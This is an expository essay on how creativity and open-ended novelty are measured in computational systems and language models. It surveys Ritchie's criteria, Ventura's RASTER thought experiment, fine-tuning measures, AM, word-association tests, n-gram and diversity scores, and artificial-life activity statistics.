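Ritchie reviewed four programs that other researchers had scored with his first 14 criteria. One was WASP, which writes four-line stanzas of Spanish verse and whose inspiring set is a single sixteenth-century sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 stanzas. With all the rating thresholds at 0.7, 24 percent of the stanzas counted as good and 5 percent as both good and untypical. Lowering only the value threshold, to 0.3, raised those figures to 68 and 21 percent for the same stanzas. No stanza appeared in the inspiring set, but a four-line stanza could hardly match a whole sonnet, so the criteria on copying were not informative.

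The same weakness made a very simple program look inventive. Dupond paraphrases sentences by replacing words with synonyms or more general terms, and its three versions scored between 0.975 and 0.985 on criterion 10a. Judges' ratings of the paraphrases depended on the question they were asked. For one version, half the sentences counted as good when judged on whether they kept the original meaning, but only 5 percent did when judged on whether they were easier to understand.

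Divago, which blends concepts such as "horse" and "bird", scored a perfect 1.0 on criteria 10a and 14 when it invented creatures, though no person had rated them. The researchers defined value as closeness to the goal they had given the program, which already guided its search, so the score mostly shows that the search worked. In the fourth study, judges found one of 21 computer-generated melodies both good and untypical, and from this the researchers concluded that the program could "produce creative melodies".

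Ritchie objected that these researchers had treated his criteria as a checklist, when he meant assessors to choose among them and defend their choice. They had also redefined typicality while keeping his formulas, which disguised what they were measuring. Some of these problems are easy to fix. An evaluator can set the thresholds before seeing any outputs, and Ritchie suggests basing them on judges' ratings of human work. He also suggests counting an output as a copy if it lies within some distance of the inspiring set, which would catch Dupond's synonyms if someone can define the distance. But he admitted that the framework does not distinguish random generation from any other method, and recommended using random programs as a baseline.

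### A random program that passes

Ventura's 2008 paper *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems* describes a hypothetical program, RASTER, that is supposed to produce black-and-white images of recognisable scenes, 450 by 350 pixels in size. RASTER sets every pixel at random, picks a random picture from the web, converts that picture to black and white, and measures the difference between the two. If the difference is small enough, it outputs its own image. Otherwise it starts again with a new random image and another picture.

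Ventura uses one rating, recognisability, for both typicality and value, and gives RASTER no inspiring set. Most of the criteria then duplicate one another, become undefined or give the same result whatever the program does. The three that remain are average value (3), the share of valued outputs (4) and avoidance of copying (10a). As the permitted difference shrinks towards zero, every image RASTER outputs becomes recognisable and all three scores approach 1, so RASTER passes all three criteria whatever the pass mark.

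A second program, iRASTER, makes its candidates by mutating and recombining an inspiring set of example images. Seven criteria now apply. iRASTER passes six (3, 4, 10a, 12, 14 and 16) and fails criterion 9, which rewards a program for reproducing its inspiring set.

Ventura also tested both programs against a criterion from the computational-creativity researcher Simon Colton, who held that people will call a program creative only if they perceive skill, imagination and appreciation in the way it works. Ventura argues that both programs qualify because they show imagination by searching at random, appreciation by comparing each candidate with a real picture, and skill by outputting only images that pass the comparison. Colton's three terms allow this conclusion, absurd as it sounds. Ventura also points out that a system might do well on a test of perception by promoting itself. That worry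 is more serious for language models, which can write a persuasive account of how they arrived at any output.

Neither program does well on the criteria closest to reframing. Both score 0 on criterion 18, because with a single rating no output can be both good and untypical. These zeros are not very reassuring, since an evaluator could restore the two ratings and have RASTER compare its images only with pictures that judges had found good but untypical, and RASTER's score on criterion 18 would then approach 1 as well.

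Several replies are open to a defender of the criteria. Ritchie never claimed that passing them was sufficient for creativity, and Colton argued only that his three qualities were necessary, as Ventura acknowledges. RASTER also needs practically unlimited time. Its images have 157,500 pixels, so an exact match with a picture would take about $2^{157,500}$ attempts on average. Ventura therefore proposes a criterion for efficiency. If $D$ is the set of discarded or unfinished attempts, the program must also satisfy

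$$\frac{|R|}{|D \cup R|} > \theta$$

RASTER would score almost nothing on this, but Ventura is less sure about iRASTER. He also considers requiring a program to pass a large share of the criteria. If only the applicable criteria count, though, RASTER passes 3 of 3 and scores higher than iRASTER, which passes 6 of 7.

The efficiency criterion rules out RASTER, but it would also give a low score to a mathematician who discards many attempts before finding the right idea. An inefficient system can still be dangerous, because if it can check its attempts easily, it can discard millions of them before producing one dangerous success.

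A simpler objection to RASTER's perfect score for avoiding copying is that, in the limit, everything it outputs is a copy of a picture on the web. Ventura excludes the web from the inspiring set, arguing that the pictures only decide which images to accept and do not guide the search. The score therefore depends on what the evaluator takes the program to have been given, and criterion 10a would fall from 1 to 0 if the evaluator counted black-and-white versions of those pictures. Ventura notes that one could also set a minimum difference to exclude exact copies.

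### Taking knowledge away

One way to find out how much a program's output depends on its makers is to remove part of what they put in. Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, used this idea to detect fine-tuning, by which they mean supplying knowledge that serves mainly to reproduce known results. (In work on language models, the term means further training.) They borrow the reasoning from Karl Popper, who held that a good scientific theory must explain more than the facts it was designed for.

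Let $K$ be all the knowledge in a program, including its rules, settings and data, and let $V_K$ be its valued outputs. The evaluator takes out some part $K'$, runs the program again, and lists the valued outputs that have vanished:

$$D_{K'} = V_K - V_{K-K'}$$

Some of these belong to the inspiring set, so the program had only reinvented them. The others are new. If at least one reinvention vanishes and nothing new does, $K'$ is fine-tuned. If some new outputs vanish too, its degree of fine-tuning is

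$$ft(K') = \frac{|D_{K'} \cap I|}{|D_{K'} - I|}$$

If removing a rule makes the program lose six known results and two new ones, $ft$ is 3. A value above 1 means the rule helped recover more known results than it helped find new ones. Colton and colleagues also give two scores for the whole program. One, $m_1$, is the fraction of the knowledge that belongs to some fine-tuned part, ignoring parts that include superfluous items. The other, $m_2$, is the highest $ft$ of any such part.

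Unlike Ritchie's criteria, this measure can distinguish between two programs with identical outputs. HR, Colton's program for forming mathematical concepts, had a rule inspired by the group theory concept of elements that are their own inverses. The same rule led HR to square numbers in number theory, which is some evidence that the rule was not just a disguised copy of its inspiration. The measure still can't show that a program changed an assumption, because a general rule may only explore within existing assumptions.

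### What AM had discovered

AM, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s to explore mathematics without a fixed goal, prompted much of this concern. It started with 115 elementary concepts, mostly about sets, and 242 heuristics, or rules of thumb, for developing them. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) reported that in one hour the program rediscovered hundreds of common concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. His thesis, *AM* (1976), was more guarded. Of some 200 concepts the program defined, it called about 130 acceptable, two dozen of them significant, and the remaining sixty or seventy "real losers".

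In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and F. K. Hanna argued that Lenat had prepared AM for its major discovery, the move from sets to numbers. As Colton and colleagues quote them, the discovery could be seen as "the result of various specially designed pieces of information". *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes how it happened. AM had generalised the idea of equal lists to lists of the same size. A heuristic called CANONIZE then put lists into a standard form by replacing every element with the same token, T, so that all lists of five things became the same list of five Ts. Lenat looked at these lists and named them "Numbers". AM never used CANONIZE again, and Haase found that the rule could not operate on the concept it had produced.

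This was in a sense a change of representation, but much of the credit belongs to the person who wrote the rule and recognised what came out. Colton and colleagues judged that $m_2$ for AM would be above 1, but they did not calculate it. A full calculation would mean testing every combination of the 242 heuristics, about $7 \times 10^{72}$ in total.

Lenat had tried some removals himself. When he deleted the concept "Equality", AM never reached numbers and spent its time on variations of data structures. AM did better in other experiments. When he gave all 115 starting concepts the same importance rating, AM still made the same major discoveries in the same order, though each took about three times as long. When he added some basic concepts of plane geometry without any new heuristics, AM derived congruent and similar triangles. But he put off systematic tests of removing heuristics, which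 would have included the most important test, running AM without CANONIZE.

Comparing AM with a crude search would also have helped. Dietterich (1987), in *Lenat's AM program*, complained that Lenat and his co-authors had offered three successive explanations of AM's success without testing any of them rigorously. He reported that a student, Weimin Shen, had written a set of operators that rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more when applied by brute force. If so, AM may have found arithmetic concepts more because interesting concepts were common near its starting point than because it was skilled at finding them.

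Lenat also saw how hard it was to say which of AM's ideas were new. He thought an idea should count as new only if neither he nor the user already knew it, because his heuristics might "unconsciously encode a path" to anything he knew. Two ideas met this standard. One concerned numbers with unusually many divisors, which Ramanujan turned out to have defined in 1915. In a footnote, Lenat mentioned a stricter standard, under which an idea must be absent from the written record of mathematics.

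### When the inspiring set is most of what people have written

For a language model, Lenat's stricter standard is close to the ordinary one, because its developers trained it on a large part of that record. Colton and colleagues advised programmers to note down the inspiring set as they worked, because it is difficult to reconstruct afterwards. The developer of a language model may have a list of the training files, but an outside evaluator usually has to guess what the model was trained on.

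Exact matching is nearly useless at this scale. Almost any paragraph a model writes differs by at least a word or two from everything in its training data, so criterion 10a is near 1, as it was for Dupond. If the evaluator counts near matches instead, the corpus is so large that nearly every output counts as a copy under a generous distance threshold. With thresholds between these extremes, the score depends largely on which one the evaluator chooses.

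An incomplete inspiring set also distorts the criteria in different directions. Suppose the evaluator of the 50 molecules learns that 20 of the 40 apparently new ones were in the training data. These 20 consist of all six valued molecules that judges had not found untypical, two of the 12 valued, untypical ones, and 12 that nobody valued. Criterion 10a drops from 0.80 to 0.40 and criterion 14 from 0.36 to 0.20. But criterion 18 rises from 0.30 to 0.50, because ten of the 20 molecules that are still new are valued and untypical. So if an evaluator has missed part of the inspiring set, 10a and 14 are upper limits on the true scores, while 18 may be too high or too low. It is likely to be too low when the unnoticed copies are mostly conventional, as one would expect.

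Removing training data can avoid some of these problems. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented a language model trained only on text from before 1931, so its inspiring set has a known end date. The domino puzzle appeared later, so the colour proof should not be in the model's training data, although similar arguments from older chess books may be. According to The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, the project's larger question is whether such a model could anticipate later discoveries. One proposed test is whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could arrive at general relativity.

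The developers also released a modern twin with the same architecture and the same amount of training computation, which talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page describes as a means of controlled comparison. In the terms of the fine-tuning measure, $K'$ is everything written since 1930, and $D_{K'}$ contains the valued outputs that only the twin produces. $K'$ is far too large for anyone to trace a lost solution to a particular text. The removal was also incomplete, as BestHub's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* reports that later notes and reprints got past the developers' filter.

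A closer equivalent would be to train two models on the same data, except that one chosen group of texts, such as everything that explains colouring arguments, is left out for one of them, and compare their solutions. Each group requires its own training run, which in practice limits the method to small models. Adjusting an existing model would take less compute but would probably be less reliable. *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery* (2026), a study of how language changes over time, found that models trained from scratch on dated text kept to historical divisions better than existing models further trained on such text.

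The evaluator would also have to sample each model many times, because a model can miss a solution by chance. A solution that a model finds in 2 percent of attempts has about a 13 percent chance of not appearing in 100 attempts. If the solution still appears, the model can reach it without having read it. If it also breaks a listed assumption, it is better evidence of reframing than any of Ritchie's scores. The evidence would still concern a small model, and extending it to a larger one would take a separate argument.

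## Scoring outputs by distance, rarity and diversity

Applying Ritchie's criteria requires people to rate every output, and leaving texts out of a model's training data means retraining it. Automatic scores need neither human ratings nor retraining, because a computer can calculate them from the outputs alone or by comparing the outputs with a large body of text.

### Distance between words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which psychologists introduced in 2021 as a test for people, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. A program then looks up each word's embedding, a list of numbers that stands for its meaning. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar embeddings. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For $n$ words with embeddings $w_1, \dots, w_n$,

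$$\text{DAT} = \frac{100}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \bigl(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\bigr)$$

The score is the average distance between pairs of words on the list, multiplied by 100, where distance is one minus cosine similarity. If three words have pairwise cosine similarities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average distance is 0.8 and the score is 80.

The formula does not measure whether the words suit any purpose. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared language models with a trivial baseline that drew nouns at random from a dictionary, and no family of models outscored the random nouns at any setting. The paper proposed a conditional version, the CDAT, in which every word must also relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", one model's list included "fragmentation", "coalition" and "harmony". The novelty formula stays the same, but a model's score counts only if its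 words are closer to their cues, on average, than random nouns are. This condition is easy to meet, and every model met it.

Parallel Association Chain Evaluation (PACE) measures how far a train of thought drifts. The model starts from a seed word and keeps adding words, each of which it associates only with the one before, as in "rock, stone, pebble, beach, sand, hourglass, time". Let $d_i$ be the average distance of the $i$-th word from all the words before it:

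$$d_i = \frac{1}{i-1} \sum_{j<i} \bigl(1 - \cos(w_i, w_j)\bigr)$$

The score for a chain of $L$ words is the average of these distances from the second word onwards:

$$\text{PACE} = \frac{d_2 + d_3 + \dots + d_L}{L-1}$$

The Remote Associates Test (RAT), from 1962, uses no embeddings. It presents three words, such as "cottage", "swiss" and "cake", and asks for one word that goes with all of them ("cheese"). The score is the share of correct answers. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues, 2025) introduces Kombine, a benchmark in which models link and blend unrelated things such as a blue whale and a mattress. The paper repeats a common criticism of the RAT, that a test of making remote associations should not have a single right answer.

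Even for people, there is little evidence that such tests predict creative achievement. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) traced the correlations linking the two in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* DAT scores correlate at about 0.32 to 0.51 with the Alternative Uses Test, in which people think of unusual uses for a common object. But two meta-analyses found correlations of only 0.17 and 0.22 between that test and people's own reports of their creative achievements, which means the test accounts for 3 to 5 percent of the variation in reported achievement.

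### Overlap with existing text

Other scores compare a text with what people have already written. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and a text has high n-gram novelty if few of its runs appear in a large corpus. The Creativity Index, from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), estimates how much of a text someone could rebuild by stitching together snippets from the web. For a chosen length $L$, let $U_L(x)$ be the share of words in text $x$ that lie outside every matching run of $L$ or more words. The index adds these shares over a range of lengths from $a$ to $b$:

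$$\text{CI}(x) = \sum_{L=a}^{b} U_L(x)$$

Suppose a 20-word sentence contains one six-word run that occurs in the corpus, and no other match of five words or more. For $L$ = 5 and 6, the share is 14/20, or 0.7. For every length from 7 to 12 it is 1, so the index over the range 5 to 12 is 7.4 out of a possible 8. Some researchers report the average instead, which here is 0.925.

The range of lengths affects the result considerably. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared plot summaries written by people and by language models. Using only $L$ = 5, the human summaries averaged 0.48 and the models' 0.26 against one corpus. Averaging over lengths 5 to 11 raised the scores to 0.87 and 0.78, narrowing the gap from 0.22 to 0.09.

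N-gram novelty only partly tracks what readers find creative. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 26 professional writers read passages closely and judge individual expressions. An expression counted as creative if it made sense by itself, fitted its context and struck the writer as novel. When n-gram novelty rose by one standard deviation, the odds that a writer judged an expression creative roughly doubled. Yet writers judged expressions in the top quarter for n-gram novelty not creative about 91 percent of the time. That figure partly reflects a low base rate, since writers found only about 7 percent of all expressions novel. A more serious problem is that about a quarter of the expressions writers did find creative had below-average n-gram novelty. One of the lowest-scoring was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers."

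Ratings by ordinary readers support the index even less. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 200 short stories, half written by people and half by models. The Creativity Index correlated at 0.07 with rated creativity and at no more than 0.11 with any of ten related qualities, including originality and surprise. Saakyan and colleagues, by contrast, found that the index predicted which of two passages expert writers preferred when one was by a trained writer and the other by a model. These results may both hold if the index mainly separates human prose from machine prose. It would then predict the choices of experts who prefer human prose, but not the ratings of readers who rate the two about equally, as those in the story study did.

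### Surprise as a change of belief

Wiggins objected that surprise belongs to whoever receives a work, so a score for surprise needs an observer. Perplexity uses a language model as the observer. A text consists of $N$ tokens, which are words or parts of words. If the model gives them the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, each based on the tokens that came before, then

$$\text{PPL} = (p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

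A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain about each token, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. Random letters therefore score very high. In the story study, perplexity had weak negative correlations with almost everything readers rated. The strongest was −0.23, with how effective the story was.

Bayesian surprise replaces the improbability of the text with the change it makes to the observer's beliefs. If $P(h)$ is the observer's confidence in a hypothesis $h$ before seeing output $x$, and $P(h \mid x)$ is their confidence afterwards, then

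$$S(x) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid x) \log_2 \frac{P(h \mid x)}{P(h)}$$

An observer who already believes a source is random learns nothing from another random string, so the string's Bayesian surprise is zero no matter how improbable it was.

Bayesian surprise is closer to what people mean by surprise, but the score depends on which hypotheses the evaluator writes down. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that dominoes can cover the board with two corners missing. The colour proof convinces them that no covering exists, which is a surprise of $\log_2(1/0.1)$, or about 3.3 bits. A computer's exhaustive search would also score 3.3 bits, because it supports the same conclusion. For the colour proof to score higher, the evaluator would also have to specify the observer's beliefs about which kinds of argument might settle the puzzle. That requires much the same advance list of assumptions as counting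 reframings. Neither Tutone and colleagues nor Lu and colleagues included Bayesian surprise in their comparisons.

### Diversity across repeated answers

An evaluator can also ask a model the same question many times and measure how much the answers vary. Albalak and colleagues call this diversity, the distance of the answers from each other, and distinguish it from deviation, their distance from a reference set. A model can score high on one and low on the other, for example when its answers are all close variations on one unfamiliar idea.

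*NoveltyBench* (2025) counts distinct answers. Its developers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers according to whether someone who had seen one would gain anything from the other. As *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) describes, they used 1,000 of the pairs to train a classifier, which then sorts a model's answers into groups of equivalents. The number of groups is the diversity score. A second score also counts quality. If $u_i$ is the quality of the $i$-th answer out of $k$, on a scale from 1 to 10, and $n_i$ is 1 if that answer starts a new group and 0 if it repeats an old one, then

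$$\text{utility} = \frac{1-p}{1-p^k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p^{\,i-1}\, n_i\, u_i$$

Here $p$ is the user's patience, which the benchmark sets at 0.8, so later answers count for less. Ten different answers of quality 8 score 8, while repeating one such answer ten times scores about 1.8. Claude 3 Opus, an older model, averaged only about two distinct answers in ten.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured similarity using embeddings of whole answers. Each model answered 100 open-ended questions 50 times each, and in 79 percent of cases the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

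But answers to the same question share a topic and often a format, so they will look similar even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 percent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt still had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. Neither study collected comparable answers from people, so it is unknown how much of this repetition is peculiar to machines.

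Counting ideas directly is also difficult, because one response can contain several. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label what each of 750 metaphors compared time to, and 80.5 percent of the responses mentioned a river. They summarised the spread as an effective number of ideas, $\exp(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i)$, where $p_i$ is the share of idea $i$. If three ideas are equally common, the effective number is 3. The effective number was 6.23 for all the responses together, but many of them offered several metaphors. Among the responses that gave just one, the effective number was 1.86.

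Low diversity is also poor evidence that a model can't produce varied ideas. Albalak and colleagues trained a small model to write short guidance for each prompt. Giving this guidance to four commercial models multiplied their number of distinct answers by between 4.5 and 10, without loss of quality. A diversity score from an ordinary prompt therefore reflects a model's propensity at least as much as its capability.

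### Four tests against seven benchmarks

In the 2026 paper where they reviewed the human evidence, Schapiro and colleagues also gave the four word tests to 55 language models to check whether the results predict the models' scores on seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks concern creative writing, two are the diversity benchmarks above, one is Kombine, and one asks for scientific research ideas based on a single keyword.

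For each pair, they calculated validity, the plain correlation between test and benchmark. Validity alone can mislead because models with more general ability do better at almost everything. Scores on Chatbot Arena's creative writing ranking, which comes from users' votes, correlate at 0.87 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam they used to measure general capability. A test might therefore predict the ranking without measuring anything specific to writing.

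Specificity over capability deals with this in three steps. The evaluator fits a straight line that predicts benchmark scores from capability, subtracts the prediction from each model's actual score, and correlates the test with what remains. Statisticians call the result a semi-partial correlation, because it removes capability from the benchmark but not from the test. If $v$ is the correlation between test and benchmark, $a$ between test and capability, and $R$ between benchmark and capability, then

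$$\text{specificity} = \frac{v - aR}{\sqrt{1 - R^2}}$$

**Illustration.** Suppose that a test correlates at 0.74 with a benchmark and at 0.66 with capability, and that the benchmark correlates at 0.87 with capability. Then

$$\frac{0.74 - 0.66 \times 0.87}{\sqrt{1 - 0.87^2}} \approx \frac{0.166}{0.493} \approx 0.34$$

More than half of the apparent relationship disappears. The 0.34 only illustrates the arithmetic, because the first two figures are rank correlations for PACE and the third is an ordinary correlation from another set of models. Using their own data, Schapiro and colleagues found that PACE had a validity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.41 on the Arena ranking.

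They also proved a limit on how high specificity can go:

$$|\text{specificity}| \leq v\sqrt{1-R^2} + |R|\sqrt{1-v^2}$$

With $R$ at 0.87, a test that matched the benchmark perfectly would have a specificity of only 0.49, because most of what it matched would be general ability. A test with a validity of 0.49 could in principle have a specificity of 1 by tracking only the part that capability leaves unexplained. An evaluator who picks the test with the highest validity may therefore choose another capability test.

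Each cell below gives validity and then specificity, with bold for results that are statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

| Benchmark | DAT | CDAT | PACE | RAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing (Arena, users' votes) | **0.49** / **0.39** | 0.00 / 0.01 | **0.71** / **0.41** | **0.62** / 0.15 |
| Creative writing (EQ-Bench, AI judge) | **0.76** / **0.53** | 0.04 / 0.01 | **0.71** / 0.30 | **0.44** / 0.08 |
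| Creative writing (Mazur, AI judges) | **0.61** / **0.68** | 0.29 / 0.39 | **0.76** / **0.52** | **0.51** / 0.28 |
| Diversity (distance between answers) | 0.30 / −0.01 | 0.25 / 0.31 | −0.05 / 0.07 | −0.24 / −0.12 |
| Diversity (distinct, useful answers) | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.17 | −0.02 / −0.01 |
| Combining ideas (Kombine) | **0.69** / 0.32 | −0.06 / −0.26 | **0.70** / 0.22 | **0.58** / 0.14 |
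| Scientific ideas (LiveIdeaBench) | 0.23 / 0.20 | 0.05 / −0.04 | **0.44** / 0.28 | 0.23 / 0.07 |

The DAT performed best. It is the only test with significant specificity on all three writing benchmarks, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Two of those benchmarks use AI judges, which may be biased, but the result also holds for the one that uses human votes. The CDAT, which also requires relevance, did not predict any of the benchmark scores. The RAT predicted writing and Kombine scores, but not after the researchers controlled for capability, so in language models it mostly reflects general ability.

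No test predicted diversity, not even the DAT, whose instructions ask for differences. GPT-5.4, the top scorer, put "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at the lowest randomness setting. Each list was varied, but the lists closely resembled one another. Further training to follow instructions seems to make a model's lists more alike. Across five pairs of models, the versions with this training averaged 81.4 on the DAT, against 77.4 for the versions without it. But over 40 lists, the versions with the training used an average of 97 different words, against 296 for the versions without it.

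A high DAT score doesn't require skill at writing, either. Schapiro and colleagues wrote a greedy algorithm that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is least similar, on average, to those already on the list. It scored 94.1, while language models averaged 81.1 and people 78.4. The algorithm clearly beat the language models, but the comparison with people is rough because the human figure uses one embedding model and the others average three. The DAT's link with writing therefore holds only for models that don't get their scores by choosing dissimilar words mechanically, and it could disappear if developers trained models to do well on the test.

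Some of the specificity figures are based on as few as 18 models. For scientific ideas, the benchmark nearest to autonomous research, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.56 or more, so a weaker correlation may exist. MMLU-Pro is a narrow measure of general ability. If it misses some broad skill that helps with both word lists and stories, the DAT's reported specificity is too high.

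### Reframing in ordinary words

Lu and colleagues came closest to testing whether such scores can pick out a reframing. They took 573 solutions that use everyday objects in ways nobody designed them for, and had language models write matching problems with conventional solutions. The Creativity Index averaged 0.76 for the unconventional solutions and 0.75 for the conventional ones, while perplexity was slightly higher for the conventional ones. They also tried a score meant to measure ideas, which extracts five core concepts from each answer and averages the embedding distances between them. In a smaller sample, both kinds of solution scored 0.402. The researchers had rephrased all the solutions in a consistent style, which removed differences in wording that might have helped the scores tell the two kinds apart. But an evaluator looking for reframing needs a score that works without those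 differences, since a new approach to a problem may be described in ordinary prose.

The colour proof uses common words with related meanings, such as "black", "white", "square" and "domino", so the distances between them are modest. A clumsy account of a failed covering could easily have higher n-gram novelty. Repeated sampling would make the scores more misleading. A model that found the proof in all of 100 attempts would get the lowest possible count of distinct answers, while a model that proposed 100 different wrong arrangements could get the highest. Someone would have to read the arguments in the answers to see which model had found the proof.

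## Testing whether a system keeps producing novelty

Evaluators usually collect the answers for a diversity score in one session, so the score doesn't show whether the system would still produce anything new after another month of running. Overseers can catch up with a system that stops after a few surprises, but they may not be able to if the surprises never stop. A system is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are both new to an observer and learnable by that observer. The first attempts to measure something like open-endedness came from artificial life, a field whose researchers build populations of simulated organisms and let them evolve.

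### Counting what persists

Mutation produces new things endlessly, and most of them are useless. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, therefore counted only the new things that last. The evaluator first chooses a kind of component to track, such as a genotype, which is an organism's full set of genes. Each component $i$ has an activity $a_i(t)$, equal to its age if it still exists at time $t$ and to zero if it is extinct. The diversity $D(t)$ is the number of components in existence. Mean activity and new activity are then

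$$\bar{A}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\, a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t)$$

New activity includes only components in a narrow range of ages, old enough that they are unlikely to have survived by luck but still fairly young. If four components have ages of 2, 10, 12 and 40, and the range runs from 8 to 14, mean activity is 16 and new activity is (10 + 12)/4, or 5.5.

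To set the range, Bedau and colleagues ran a second population, called a neutral shadow. Births and deaths in the shadow happen at the same times as in the real population, but to randomly chosen organisms, so its components survive by luck alone. The researchers chose a range around the age at which a component is equally likely to have come from either population. They also subtracted the shadow's activity from the real run's and sorted the results into three classes.

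| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Where they found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: no adaptive activity | Bounded | Zero | Zero | Every neutral shadow; Echo at extreme mutation rates |
| 2: bounded activity | Bounded | Positive | Bounded | Echo at some moderate settings |
| 3: unbounded activity | Unbounded | Positive | Bounded | The fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's simulation of agents that fight, trade and mate. One fossil data set covered 7,111 families of organisms, and the other covered 3,358 families of marine animals. "Unbounded" means that the highest value so far keeps growing at least in proportion to time, which no finite record can establish. The fossil record also exaggerates the growth in diversity, because scientists have more fossils to study from recent periods than from older ones.

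An evaluator could apply these statistics to an AI agent that saves the functions it writes. The functions would be the components, a function's activity would be the number of tasks in which the agent used it, and the shadow would keep and discard functions at random. But the evaluator has to choose the components in advance, and Bedau and colleagues acknowledge that the statistics can't directly detect a new kind of component. For example, an evaluator tracking arrangements of dominoes would never count the colour proof. Bedau and colleagues expected major changes to show up indirectly, as the arrival of multicellular life would show up in a count of cell types.

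### Whether a dull system can pass

The test would mean little if a trivial baseline reached class 3. Maley tried to build such a baseline in *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999). In his third model, parasites with 32-bit genotypes spread across a 256 by 256 grid of hosts. A parasite could displace its neighbour if it matched the host's fixed genotype at least as well. Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full. Until then, diversity and mean activity kept rising and new activity stayed positive. He therefore placed the model in the same class as life on Earth, but admitted that "no one would be satisfied" with it as open-ended evolution.

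Alastair Channon rejected the claim because Maley had studied only the model's early growth, and because the model had shown less new activity than its shadow. Maley had expected the model to overtake its shadow later. In *Passing the ALife test*, Channon (2001) reported that his own candidate, Geb, a world of up to 400 agents controlled by evolving neural networks, was the first artificial system to pass without continuing human intervention.

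Channon then described two weaknesses in the test and repaired them in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006). A shadow that runs separately for millions of steps drifts too far from the real population to be a fair comparison, so he reset it to match the real one every thousand steps. With this change, a component gained activity only if it survived in the real run and not in the shadow. The second weakness was that a single component that never dies can make mean activity grow forever, so he also required median activity to grow. Geb passed again in 15 of 20 runs. In the other five, the population effectively died out or stopped reproducing.

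According to Channon, Stout and Spector tested the revised method in 2005 by designing a series of systems that nobody would think lifelike and trying, without success, to get them into class 3. With simple fitness rules, they found a trade-off between producing innovations and keeping them. To do both, a system would need a fitness rule that always requires something new yet leaves old adaptations useful, and they doubted that any simple, uninteresting rule could do this. The revised test therefore held up better against trivial systems than Ritchie's criteria did against RASTER, though the result covers only the designs Stout and Spector tried.

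*The MODES Toolbox* (Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, 2019) describes how even the median component age can mislead. A component's age is the same whether it spread as an improvement or selection merely preserved it unchanged. If selection preserves just over half the components, the median age can rise forever while the rest of the population innovates no more than a class 2 system would.

Normalisation can also reverse the conclusion about whether a system is open-ended. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) applied the statistics to the genes of agents in ToLSim, a simulation of the tree of life. Total activity grew without bound, but normalised activity appeared bounded and new activity stayed at zero, so they concluded that ToLSim is probably not open-ended.

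An overseer may learn very little even from a genuine pass. Channon could explain Geb's first dominant species, whose agents turn in circles while trying to fight and mate, and some of the rivals that learned to attack it. Later behaviour was too complex for him to analyse, and identifying new behaviours became impossible in practice. The statistics showed that fragments of genetic code survived because they were useful, but he could not say what most of them were useful for.

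### Variation and changes to the model

Dolson and colleagues treat open-endedness as a matter of degree, so they replace the classes with four measures: change, novelty, complexity and ecology (the diversity of coexisting forms). A population that keeps returning to old forms shows change without novelty. Complexity and diversity can't keep growing unless the population keeps producing novelty. Because shadows are hard to build for many systems, their toolbox also includes a filter based on how long lineages persist.

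Separate measures help evaluators compare versions of one system. Lisa Soros used an early version of the framework on Chromaria, a world of coloured agents, and found strong evidence that change and novelty depend on three conditions. One is that agents must meet a minimum standard before they reproduce. An evaluator could similarly run an AI agent with and without its saved memory and see which of the four measures falls.

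None of this separates a new arrangement of familiar parts from a new kind of thing. *Defining and simulating open-ended novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016) draws this distinction using two levels of description. A model describes the system, and a meta-model supplies the concepts for writing models. Variation changes the values of things already in the model, innovation changes the model, and emergence changes the meta-model. The paper counts only innovation and emergence as open-ended.

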